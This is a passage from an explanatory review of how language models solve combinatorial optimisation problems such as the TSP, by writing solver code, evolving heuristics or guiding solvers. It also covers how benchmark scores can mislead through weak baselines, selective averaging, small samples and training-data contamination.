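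One program had to handle all instances of a problem, with 256 seconds per instance. The model could revise its program up to four times if it crashed, gave badly formatted output or ran too slowly on trial instances, but received no feedback on whether the answers were correct. The table gives the percentage of instances solved correctly, then the percentage of returned answers that were correct.

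| Method | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own search in Python | 63.4 / 81.2 | 60.6 / 85.6 | 29.1 / 60.9 |
| CP-SAT through Python | 70.2 / 89.3 | 71.6 / 87.8 | 43.9 / 83.9 |
| CP-SAT through MiniZinc | 52.2 / 92.4 | 54.4 / 92.5 | 30.0 / 88.8 |

Handing the search to the CP-SAT solver through Python raised the share of correct answers by 7 to 15 percentage points. One reason is that a solver only returns solutions that satisfy the stated constraints, while a search the model writes itself can stop and return an answer that violates them. For example, in a problem that required fitting small squares into a large one without overlap, GPT-5.3-Codex's program put every square in the same corner when its search reached its built-in limit.

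Stating constraints for a solver isn't enough by itself to improve results, though. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini solved fewer instances through MiniZinc than with their own Python searches. Both solver conditions used CP-SAT, so the likely cause is that the models write MiniZinc less well than Python.

The test also favours solvers in two ways. On the 42 optimisation problems, only an optimal answer counts, so a heuristic that always comes within 1 per cent of the optimum but never reaches it scores zero. The results cover only 2,565 of the 4,577 instances, because Wang and colleagues dropped those that their reference solver could not check in 256 seconds. A fast heuristic is most useful on instances too hard for an exact solver, and the dropped instances probably include many of these.

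### Asking for a faster search

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that also asked for efficiency and suggested techniques such as tighter bounds and ways to skip hopeless branches. For the two stronger models, the share of correct answers rose or fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V3.2 using CP-SAT through Python, it fell from 43.9 to 36.5 per cent. The programs seldom became much faster. In the two Python conditions, among instances solved under both prompts, 40 to 63 per cent took longer with the program written for the efficiency prompt.

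In one problem, about planning runs of a printing press, GPT-5.3-Codex's first program used CP-SAT to minimise the number of pressings directly. The "efficient" program instead tested possible totals one at a time and limited how far any single product could exceed its order. The model had not proved that the best plan always respects this limit. On some instances the best plan exceeds it, so the program rejected the true optimum and returned a worse total. The share of instances solved correctly fell from 100 to 43 per cent.

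Wang and colleagues call this the "heuristic trap" and advise using models to state problems, not to speed up the search. Their results support checking any shortcut a model adds, but are weaker evidence that shortcuts usually do harm. The paper describes six risky code patterns. In programs with any of the four most common ones, correctness rose slightly on average for both stronger models. The most damaging pattern, in which the program looks for a solution that matches a presumed optimum, lowered correctness by 33 points on average but appeared in only two programs.

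### Mistakes in translation

In the same study, Wang and colleagues examined 750 wrong answers to see where translation goes wrong. The answers came from the 12 problems that caused most of the trouble when the model used CP-SAT through Python. The researchers attributed 38 per cent to constraints the model left out, 36 per cent to confusion about how to write the answer, 16 per cent to the model's use of a textbook version of the problem that did not fit, and 10 per cent to misread codes in the data, such as a zero that meant "free" rather than "no road".

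One example of the textbook mistake involves the travelling purchaser problem, in which a buyer must collect a list of goods from markets in different cities at the lowest total cost and may skip unneeded cities. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required a round trip through every city, as in the TSP. They seem to have matched the problem to a familiar one and missed the difference. Tests with reworded problems check for the same weakness in direct answers.

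Not all of these mistakes show poor understanding. In a problem about matching kidney donors with patients, all three models marked an unmatched pair by linking it to itself. The checking program required a different notation, so it rejected the answers.

A program can also run without errors and still give unusable answers. In *FrontierOR*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues argue that practical problems often require an algorithm that exploits the problem's structure, which is harder to write than a plain call to a solver. They gave models one attempt to write such an algorithm for each of 180 tasks. The code ran 98 per cent of the time for GPT-5.3-Codex and 93 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but the strongest models reached feasible solutions only 60 to 62 per cent of the time.

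### Running out of time

Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write routes directly, and their results seem to count against generating code instead. They compared their model with three systems that turn a description into a solver program, giving each about 11 seconds per instance. The table gives the percentage of delivery plans that were feasible, then the average percentage gap of the feasible plans.

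| Method (solver) | 10–30 places | 40–60 | 70–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMOPT (CPLEX) | 100 / 2.6 | 63 / 35.3 | 5 / 69.0 |
| DRoC (Gurobi) | 100 / 8.0 | 78 / 48.5 | 9 / 96.5 |
| ORLM (COPT) | 100 / 13.8 | 97 / 163.0 | 90 / 192.0 |
| Trained model, no solver | 100 / 1.7 | 100 / 4.6 | 100 / 7.2 |

On the largest instances, two of the systems almost never produced a valid plan in time. ORLM usually did, but its plans were nearly three times as long as the reference plans.

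The programs probably stated the problem adequately but in a form that a general solver handles slowly. Misunderstanding is an unlikely cause, since all three systems gave valid plans for every small instance. The researchers' own general formulation for Gurobi also did badly on the CVRP. By contrast, OR-Tools' routing heuristic had an average gap of 8.8 per cent on the largest instances, close to the trained model's 7.2. So an experienced programmer would call a routing solver instead of writing out general constraints, and a language model could do the same.

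On the plain TSP with 70 to 100 places, LLMOPT and DRoC found a valid trip every time, with average gaps of 7.4 and 2.5 per cent. The CVRP failures are therefore better evidence about the formulation chosen and the 11-second limit than about solver-writing in general.

### Evolving a heuristic

A model can also improve a program over many rounds. The best-known example is FunSearch, which researchers at Google DeepMind and their collaborators presented in *Nature*. It searches for a program that can be used on many instances, unlike OPRO, which searches for a solution to one.

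In bin packing, for example, items arrive one by one and each has to go into a box before the next is known. A fixed program gives every box a score and puts the item in the box with the highest score. The usual "best fit" rule favours the box with the least room to spare. If the next item has size 3 and two boxes have room for 3 and 5, it goes into the first. FunSearch replaces this scoring rule as follows:

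1. The prompt shows the model some of the best scoring functions so far.
2. The model writes a new function.
3. A program runs the function on a set of instances and counts the boxes used.
4. Good functions go into a collection, from which the system draws the examples for later prompts.

Successors such as Evolution of Heuristics (EoH) also store a written description of the idea behind each function. The model generates variations on existing code, and the computer tests them and selects which to keep. After the search, the best function runs without the model.

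On instances with 5,000 items, Chen and colleagues report gaps of 0.69 per cent for FunSearch, 0.66 per cent for EoH and 0.33 per cent for their own system, DRAGON, measured against a lower bound on the number of boxes. But DRAGON had an easier task, because it starts from a rule that sorts all the items by size before packing any, while FunSearch and EoH designed their functions for items that arrive one at a time. DRAGON also took 488 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for FunSearch's finished rule.

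Evolved rules for the TSP are less impressive. Jiang and colleagues tested the best published tour-building rules from three such systems on five TSPLIB instances with 51 to 76 cities. The average gaps were 9.4 per cent for AEL, 10.1 per cent for ReEvo and 12.3 per cent for MCTS-AHD.

A rule can also fail badly on maps unlike those used to evolve it. *ViTSP* (Yin, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports results for EoH on larger TSPLIB maps, with a gap of 3.1 per cent on a map with 4,461 places but 597 per cent on one with 1,060. On the second map, farthest insertion had a gap of 12 per cent and took half a second.

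As with OPRO, much of an evolved heuristic's quality may come from testing and selection, so a good one is weaker evidence of the model's ability than a good program written in one attempt. Random edits to a program usually break it, though, so a model that can reliably write working variants is at least a useful source of candidates.

### Choosing where a solver should look

ViTSP leaves even more of the work to specialised software. It begins with a trip from LKH-3 and then tries to shorten it:

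1. A program draws the trip as a picture and shows it to vision-language models, which take images as well as text.
2. The models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, choose rectangular regions that look worth improving. The prompt also lists earlier choices and how much each one shortened the trip.
3. The program removes all links to places inside a rectangle, leaving loose places and intact pieces of the old trip.
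4. Concorde looks for the shortest way to join them, within a time limit.
5. The program keeps the new trip if it is shorter. It stops after five steps in a row without an improvement.

In step 4, each intact piece has a fixed entrance and exit, so the distances to it and from it can differ. Concorde accepts only symmetric problems, so the program adds a dummy copy of each piece and sets the distances so that the piece and its copy stay together. If a rectangle contains too many places, the model receives an enlarged picture and chooses a smaller region.

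Yin and colleagues tested ViTSP on 33 TSPLIB maps with 1,000 to 85,900 places. The average gap was 0.24 per cent, compared with 0.31 for LKH-3 when it had a similar amount of time. Concorde alone averaged 0.34 per cent, but that figure leaves out the two largest maps, on which it failed. Averaging the results for single maps by size shows where the advantage lies:

| Average gap | 22 maps under 4,000 places | 11 maps over 4,000 places |
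|---|---|---|
| LKH-3, default settings | 0.64% | 1.34% |
| LKH-3, extra time | 0.07% | 0.78% |
| ViTSP, starting from LKH-3 | 0.11% | 0.52% |
| ViTSP, starting from farthest insertion | 3.3% | 5.1% |

On the smaller maps, giving LKH-3 more time worked slightly better than adding a vision model. ViTSP was better on the larger maps, where there is more left to improve after the first trip. The last row shows how much ViTSP depends on a good start. On one map with 1,577 places, farthest insertion left a gap of 17.61 per cent, and ViTSP did not reduce it in about a minute.

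The vision models only choose regions and never decide the order of the places. To measure how much their choices help, Yin and colleagues replaced them with random ones. Choosing random rectangles or random stretches of the trip also shortened it, but the final trips were usually longer than ViTSP's. On the largest map, random stretches shortened the trip faster at first. The random rectangles also had random sizes, so part of the models' advantage may come from choosing rectangles of a useful size rather than from spotting weak parts of the trip.

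### When the model also solves the pieces

DRAGON divides the problem in a similar way but gives the language model both jobs. The model marks a segment of the current solution that seems poor. A program compresses everything else into a few fixed rules, such as which links the new trip must keep. The model then solves the small problem in text. If its answer breaks a rule, the program records the attempt and why it failed, and the model tries again. The system sometimes accepts a slightly worse segment because doing so can make later improvements possible.

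This lets a model work on very large instances even if it would make mistakes in a long route. With GPT-4o, DRAGON had an average gap of 12.2 per cent on 77 TSPLIB maps and 20.2 per cent on 19 delivery problems. The better of two versions of ReEvo had gaps of 13.1 and 24.2 per cent.

DRAGON's gaps are much larger than ViTSP's. On the seven TSPLIB maps with 5,000 to 20,000 places that both papers cover, DRAGON's gap averaged 15.4 per cent and ViTSP's 0.56 per cent. Part of the difference comes from the starting point. DRAGON starts from a simple insertion heuristic, and when ViTSP also started from an insertion heuristic, its average gap on these maps was 4.9 per cent. Farthest insertion, a simple rule that runs in seconds or a few minutes, averaged 15.7 per cent on its own, so DRAGON's finished trips were about as long as the ones it produces.

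Chen and colleagues also found that a solver gave the shortest trips of the methods they tried for repairing segments. They still prefer the all-model version because connecting a solver to a new problem takes expertise, which is a reasonable argument for unusual problems but a weak one for the TSP.

### What a correct program shows

To write a correct program for an unfamiliar problem, a model has to identify the decisions to be made, the constraints on them and the objective. This is a substantial part of understanding optimisation, and the travelling purchaser problem shows that it takes more than recognising a familiar name. A program that still works on large instances is evidence of a further skill, choosing methods that suit the problem.

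A model that writes code or calls a solver does not have to compare many arrangements itself. With a solver, DeepSeek-V3.2 got most of OPT-Engine's hard TSP instances right, so it usually understood the task. Most of its failures when it worked in text must therefore have come from the search or the arithmetic. The result does not show which of the two caused those failures, or whether a better model could do both without a program.

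A stricter experiment would have a model write a search procedure as code and then work through the same steps in text, without running the code, on a small instance. If the program found the best trip and the model did not, the model would be able to write a method that it could not follow reliably. If both succeeded, researchers could try larger instances to find the size at which the written working failed.

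## Why are these claims hard to test?

A model's score on a combinatorial problem depends partly on which instances are used, which methods it is compared with and how failed answers are treated. Each of these choices can make a result look better or worse than it is, and simple calculations often show by how much.

### What would a program without any skill score?

With five places there are only 12 possible round trips, so a random order is optimal about 8 per cent of the time, and the best of eight random orders is optimal half the time. With ten places, the best of eight is optimal about once in 23,000 tests. Masoud and colleagues tried to allow for chance with a randomness score, but NLCO and ConstraintBench report no chance score.

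The size of an instance can be a poor guide to the number of possible answers. One of NLCO's 43 problems is to find the lowest-cost path through a grid, where the cost also depends on which links the path combines. In one family of instances, Jiang and colleagues use square grids with links that lead only right or up. The largest has 25 points and just 70 paths from corner to corner, while a travelling salesman problem (TSP) with 25 places has about 3 × 10²³ possible round trips. Their method for generating another family can produce a single row of points, which has only one path, so any valid answer is optimal. On average, the models solved 65 per cent of the large path instances and 5 per cent of the large TSP instances. Much of that difference may come from the number of possible answers.

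Simple rules can also solve some instances outright. In another NLCO problem, the solver picks up to k sets that together cover as many items as possible. On the small instances, k is 1 or 2 and averages 1.34, so 33 of the 50 instances must have k = 1, and solving those only requires picking the largest set. The models' 96 per cent on the small instances is therefore weak evidence of search. Jiang and colleagues did filter out trivial cases in their strip-packing problem, for example by replacing instances where the best height barely exceeded the tallest rectangle.

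A quality score is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score of a random feasible plan. Tso and colleagues report that feasible answers in ConstraintBench reached 89 to 96 per cent of the optimal value on average, depending on the model. If the best plan costs 100, a random feasible plan costs 108 and the model's plan costs 105, the model scores 95 per cent but has closed only three-eighths of the gap between the random plan and the best one. Tso and colleagues plan to add tighter limits, such as a minimum profit of 93 per cent of the optimum, so that a merely feasible plan no longer scores so well.

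### Comparing methods at equal numbers of attempts

A fair test of a loop such as OPRO gives every method the same instances, the same starting trips and the same number of scored trips. Invalid and repeated proposals have to count, because the method used up an attempt on them. Four conditions would separate the possible sources of improvement:

- random trips
- random exchanges of two legs in the best trip so far
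- trips from the model without any past attempts in the prompt
- trips from the model with past attempts and their scores

The difference between the two model conditions measures what the feedback adds. Comparing the full loop with random exchanges shows whether the model chooses its changes better than chance.

Attempts are harder to count for a reasoning model, which compares trips in its own working, but the number of tokens it writes allows a rough estimate. GPT-5.1 wrote about 16,600 tokens per large NLCO instance. If writing out a trip and adding up its length takes 40 tokens, that is enough for about 400 trips, so it would be reasonable to compare the model with a search program limited to 400 trips. Giving the program the same running time as the model would allow it millions of trips. That comparison would show which method is more useful in practice, while limiting the program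 to the same number of attempts shows how well the model chooses which trips to try.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Researchers usually average the gap over feasible answers only, since an invalid answer has no meaningful cost. This can favour the model that fails more often. Take two imaginary models and 100 instances:

| | Gap on 80 easy instances | Gap on 20 hard instances | Average over feasible answers |
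|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30% | 7.6% |
| Model B | 4% | no valid answers | 4.0% |

Model B has the better average even though it did worse on every instance. One remedy is to replace each failed answer with the trip that a simple heuristic would give. If those trips had a gap of 40 per cent on the hard instances, model B's average gap would rise to 11.2 per cent.

NLCO may contain a case of this. On large instances, Grok 4.1 Fast had an average gap of about 15.5 per cent and GPT-5.1 had one of about 19 per cent, after conversion from logarithms. But Grok gave no feasible answer on 16 per cent of the instances, compared with 4.5 per cent for GPT-5.1, and found fewer optimal solutions. The averages cannot show which model did better on the instances that both answered. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem in a separate plot, which shows how often each model comes within a given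 factor of the best answer that any model found and counts a failed answer as infinitely bad.

In ConstraintBench, Claude Opus 4.6's feasible answers had higher average quality than GPT-5.2's (96.0 against 93.8 per cent), but it produced them less often (49 against 64 per cent of tasks). Tso and colleagues suggest that constraint reasoning may be partly independent of general ability, but the mix of tasks also contributes to the difference in quality. Routing plans, which have a median gap of nearly 10 per cent, make up 16 of GPT-5.2's 128 feasible answers and 2 of Claude's 98. This lowers GPT-5.2's average, though probably by less than the 2.2 points separating the two models.

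### The best of several answers

A study that reports only the best of eleven answers can make an unreliable model look dependable. If each answer has a 20 per cent chance of being optimal and the answers are independent, the probability that at least one is optimal is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91 per cent.

The calculation fails if the model always solves the same fifth of the instances and never solves the rest, because the best of eleven answers is then optimal only 20 per cent of the time. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, so a study should report both the single-answer rate and the best-of-eleven rate. It should also report how the best answer was chosen, because a user without a scoring program may not be able to tell which of the eleven is best.

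Researchers can also select among whole runs. Peran and colleagues note that only 4 of 140 independent FunSearch runs found its best-known mathematical result, a large cap set (a set of points with no three in a line). Anyone can check that the set is valid, however many runs it took to find. But a team that repeated the search ten times would have about a 75 per cent chance of not finding it. Peran and colleagues recommend that researchers report the spread of results over all runs and label claims that outsiders cannot reproduce because the system is closed.

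### How many instances are enough?

GPT-4 with OPRO found the best trip on all five maps with ten places and on none of the five maps with 50 places. With only five maps of each size, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for its true success rate are wide, running from 48 to 100 per cent for ten places and from 0 to 52 per cent for 50. The lower limit for ten places is 48 per cent because a method with that success rate would still solve all five maps about 2.5 per cent of the time (0.48⁵), which is the conventional cut-off for each end of the interval.

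Yang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 needed 438 rounds to find the best trip on maps with 20 places, with a standard error of 0.0. Both figures come from a single successful run, so we can't tell from them how much the number of rounds varies.

ConstraintBench has 20 tasks per domain. No model found an optimal routing plan in any of the 20 routing tasks, but with so few tasks, each model's true success rate could still be as high as 17 per cent. GPT-5.2 produced feasible routing plans for 80 per cent of tasks and GPT-5.2-pro for 65 per cent, a difference of three tasks. Tso and colleagues reran 20 tasks and got identical outputs, which shows that the result is repeatable but not that it would hold if the prompt changed slightly.

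NLCO is much larger, with 2,150 instances per size tier. The margin of error for a model's overall rate on one tier is about two percentage points. This is small enough to separate Gemini 3 Flash (60.9 per cent optimal on large instances) from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (53.0), but not Claude from o4-mini (53.1) or Grok (53.4). Each problem has only 50 instances per tier, so the margin for one model on one problem is 14 points either way when the rate is 50 per cent.

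A study needs nearly 400 instances per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50 and 60 per cent. Fewer are enough if both models get the same instances and tend to fail on the same ones. Tso and colleagues paid $0.50 to $3.00 per task, depending on the model. At those prices, 400 instances would cost $200 to $1,200 per model, which helps explain why samples are small.

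### Measures that disagree

Some studies of neural networks score a trip by how many links it shares with the optimal one. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) tested a measure of this kind, called F1, on a graph network trained for the TSP. Across different versions of the network, F1 stayed above 90 per cent while the share of trips that were optimal ranged from 0 to 96 per cent. The network is not a language model, but the measure would behave the same way with one.

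A small rise in overlap, the share of links a model gets right, can greatly increase the share of perfect trips. If a model gets each of 100 links right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, all 100 are right only 13 per cent of the time. At 0.999, all 100 are right 90 per cent of the time. The overlap has risen by less than two percentage points, and the share of perfect trips by 77. A few wrong links can also split the route into separate loops, so a high overlap does not guarantee a valid trip.

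Overlap can also penalise optimal trips. On the four-town road, the two optimal trips share only two of their four links. The third trip, which has a gap of 12.5 per cent, also shares two links with the first. If the first trip is the reference, the second and third trips get the same overlap score, even though only the second is optimal.

Yu and colleagues therefore count a trip as correct if it is valid and as short as the best trip from Concorde. This measure has the opposite weakness, because a trip that is slightly too long counts as a complete failure. On instances of 101 to 200 places with random distances, the heuristic program Linkern found the best trip only 38.8 per cent of the time, but its trips through 200 places were apparently about 0.3 per cent too long on average.

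Accepting answers within a set tolerance of the optimum helps, but the size of the tolerance can change which problems look harder. In ConstraintBench, 34.2 per cent of job-shop answers and 10.8 per cent of order-fulfilment answers were feasible and within 0.1 per cent of the optimum. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the job-shop figure stays at 34.2 per cent, while the order-fulfilment figure rises to 36.7 per cent, slightly above it.

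When a model writes code to solve the problem, the program can be wrong and still return the right cost. Suppose the two vans in the earlier delivery example held 12 parcels each instead of ten. The 30-block plan would then be allowed, so a program that left out the load limit would still get full marks. Peran and colleagues describe an evaluation in which a model could match the optimal cost with only half of the constraints. One check is to tighten a limit and see whether the best cost changes. If it never does, the program has probably left that constraint out.

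The reference answers may also be wrong. Peran and colleagues cite error rates of 15 to 54 per cent in collections of problems used to test solver programs. For one collection, MAMO-Complex, they list a best score of 85.8 per cent and an error rate of at least 20 per cent. A system that solved every problem correctly would score at most 80 per cent on that collection. Either the best system matched some of the wrong answers, or its score comes from a corrected version of the collection.

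### Could the model have seen the answers?

TSPLIB has been public since 1991, and websites and papers have published the best trip lengths and many of the best trips. A language model's training data may include them.

Researchers have several ways to prevent this:

- **Sub-sampling** takes a few places from a published map. There are nearly 16 billion ways to choose ten of berlin52's 52 places, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a particular selection.
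- **Relabelling** changes the names or numbers of the places, which makes a memorised list of numbers useless. The coordinates may still give the map away.
- **Rescaling** changes the coordinates. NLCO's program stretches the two axes of its vehicle routing maps separately, which also changes the relative distances, so a remembered plan may no longer be the best.
- **Fresh generation** draws new numbers. Yang and colleagues did this for OPRO, and Tso and colleagues built new scenarios for ConstraintBench. The protection lasts only until the instances are published and enter training data, so a good benchmark also needs a generator that can make new ones.

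NLCO combines the first three methods for its TSP instances. But Jiang and colleagues did not test models on the original maps as well as the disguised ones, so their results do not show how much memory would have helped.

A simple test could help show whether a model is remembering published maps. A researcher could give it TSPLIB maps and rotated, relabelled copies of them, then compare the scores. Rotating a map by 90 degrees changes the coordinates but not the distances, so the best trip stays the same. A model that did clearly better on the originals would probably be remembering them. The test could detect only a large effect, because TSPLIB has just 110 instances and most are too big for a model to answer directly.

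Some indirect evidence suggests that older models did not simply recite published routes. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, OPRO with GPT-4o had a gap of 96 per cent on berlin52, one of the most widely used instances. This doesn't rule out memorised answers in other models or on other instances.

### Conditions that change the result

Some chat products run code when they answer a question, and the user may not notice. A correct route through 20 towns may then come from a search program rather than directly from the model. Iklassov and colleagues' results with a code interpreter have this weakness. Yu and colleagues decline to compare FloydNet with a study of ChatGPT because ChatGPT had solved the study's tasks by running Python. A test of direct answering should use an interface with tools switched off and keep the full record of each response.

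A token limit can make a model fail a task it would have solved with more tokens. On 13 ConstraintBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's answer was missing or unreadable. If it had given feasible answers on all 13, its feasibility rate would have been 55.5 per cent instead of 49.0.

Token limits in NLCO differed widely between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 could write up to 8,192 tokens without reasoning, while Jiang and colleagues set no limit of their own when reasoning was on. A map with 25 places has 300 distances. If each takes about 40 tokens to work out, all of them need about 12,000 tokens, which exceeds the 8,192-token limit. Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from being allowed to write more tokens.

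Reasoning settings can also differ between models. In ConstraintBench, OpenAI's models ran at high effort, while Google's model used its default setting. This makes it harder to interpret the large differences between companies' models in how often they produced feasible routing plans.

Differences in rounding or units cause smaller errors, but a strict scoring rule can magnify them. TSPLIB's rules round each distance on maps such as berlin52 to a whole number, so the best trip has a length of 7,542 rather than about 7,544.4. A program that requires an exact match would reject an optimal trip if it compared a length based on rounded distances with one based on unrounded distances. Gemini 3 Pro Preview once made a unit error, reporting a return of 0.1057 as 105.7, which would have affected its score if ConstraintBench did not recalculate every result.

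Finally, the model itself may change. Yang and colleagues report results for "gpt-3.5-turbo" and "gpt-4", names that OpenAI used for a series of versions. Liu and colleagues later got a much larger gap for OPRO with GPT-3.5, and a change of version is one of several possible causes. Once a company withdraws a version, nobody can rerun it to check. Open-weight models avoid this problem, because researchers can keep a copy.

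### A test protocol

A convincing test of direct answering on the TSP could follow these steps:

1. Before the test, choose the sizes and the main score, and publish both.
2. Generate 400 new maps at each size and find the best trips with Concorde. Add some published maps with rotated, relabelled copies to check for memory.
3. Run random orders, nearest neighbour and 2-opt on the same maps. If the model works in a loop, allow every method the same number of scored trips.
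4. Switch tools off, and set a token limit high enough to cut off fewer than 1 per cent of answers. Record the model version, the settings and the full output, and include at least one open-weight model.
5. Collect several answers per map, and report single answers separately from the best of the group.
6. Check and measure every trip with an independent program. Count failures as misses, and replace them with nearest-neighbour trips when averaging the gap.
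7. Report the share of optimal trips and the spread of gaps, with confidence intervals.

The three best-documented tests meet some of these requirements:

| Requirement | OPRO's TSP test | NLCO | ConstraintBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instances | Yes | Yes, many cut from public ones | Yes |
| Proven optimum as reference | Yes | Not for every problem | Yes |
| Random and simple baselines | Simple rules only | No | No |
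| Rival with an equal budget | No | No | No |
| Failures included | In the gap, not in the number of rounds | In the optimal rate, not in the average gap | In the optimal rate, not in average quality |
| 400 instances per comparison | No, 5 per size | Overall, but 50 per problem and size | No, 200 overall and 20 per domain |
| Several answers per instance | Only within the loop | For four models | No, apart from 20 repeated tasks |
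| Same token limit for all models | Matters little, as answers are short | No | Yes |
| Open-weight models | No | Yes, eight | No |

The lack of a comparison with another method given the same budget matters most for OPRO, because its loop contributes to the result. For NLCO and ConstraintBench, simple baselines would be the most useful addition, and they would need no further calls to a language model. Anyone with the instances could run nearest neighbour on all of NLCO's TSP maps in seconds.
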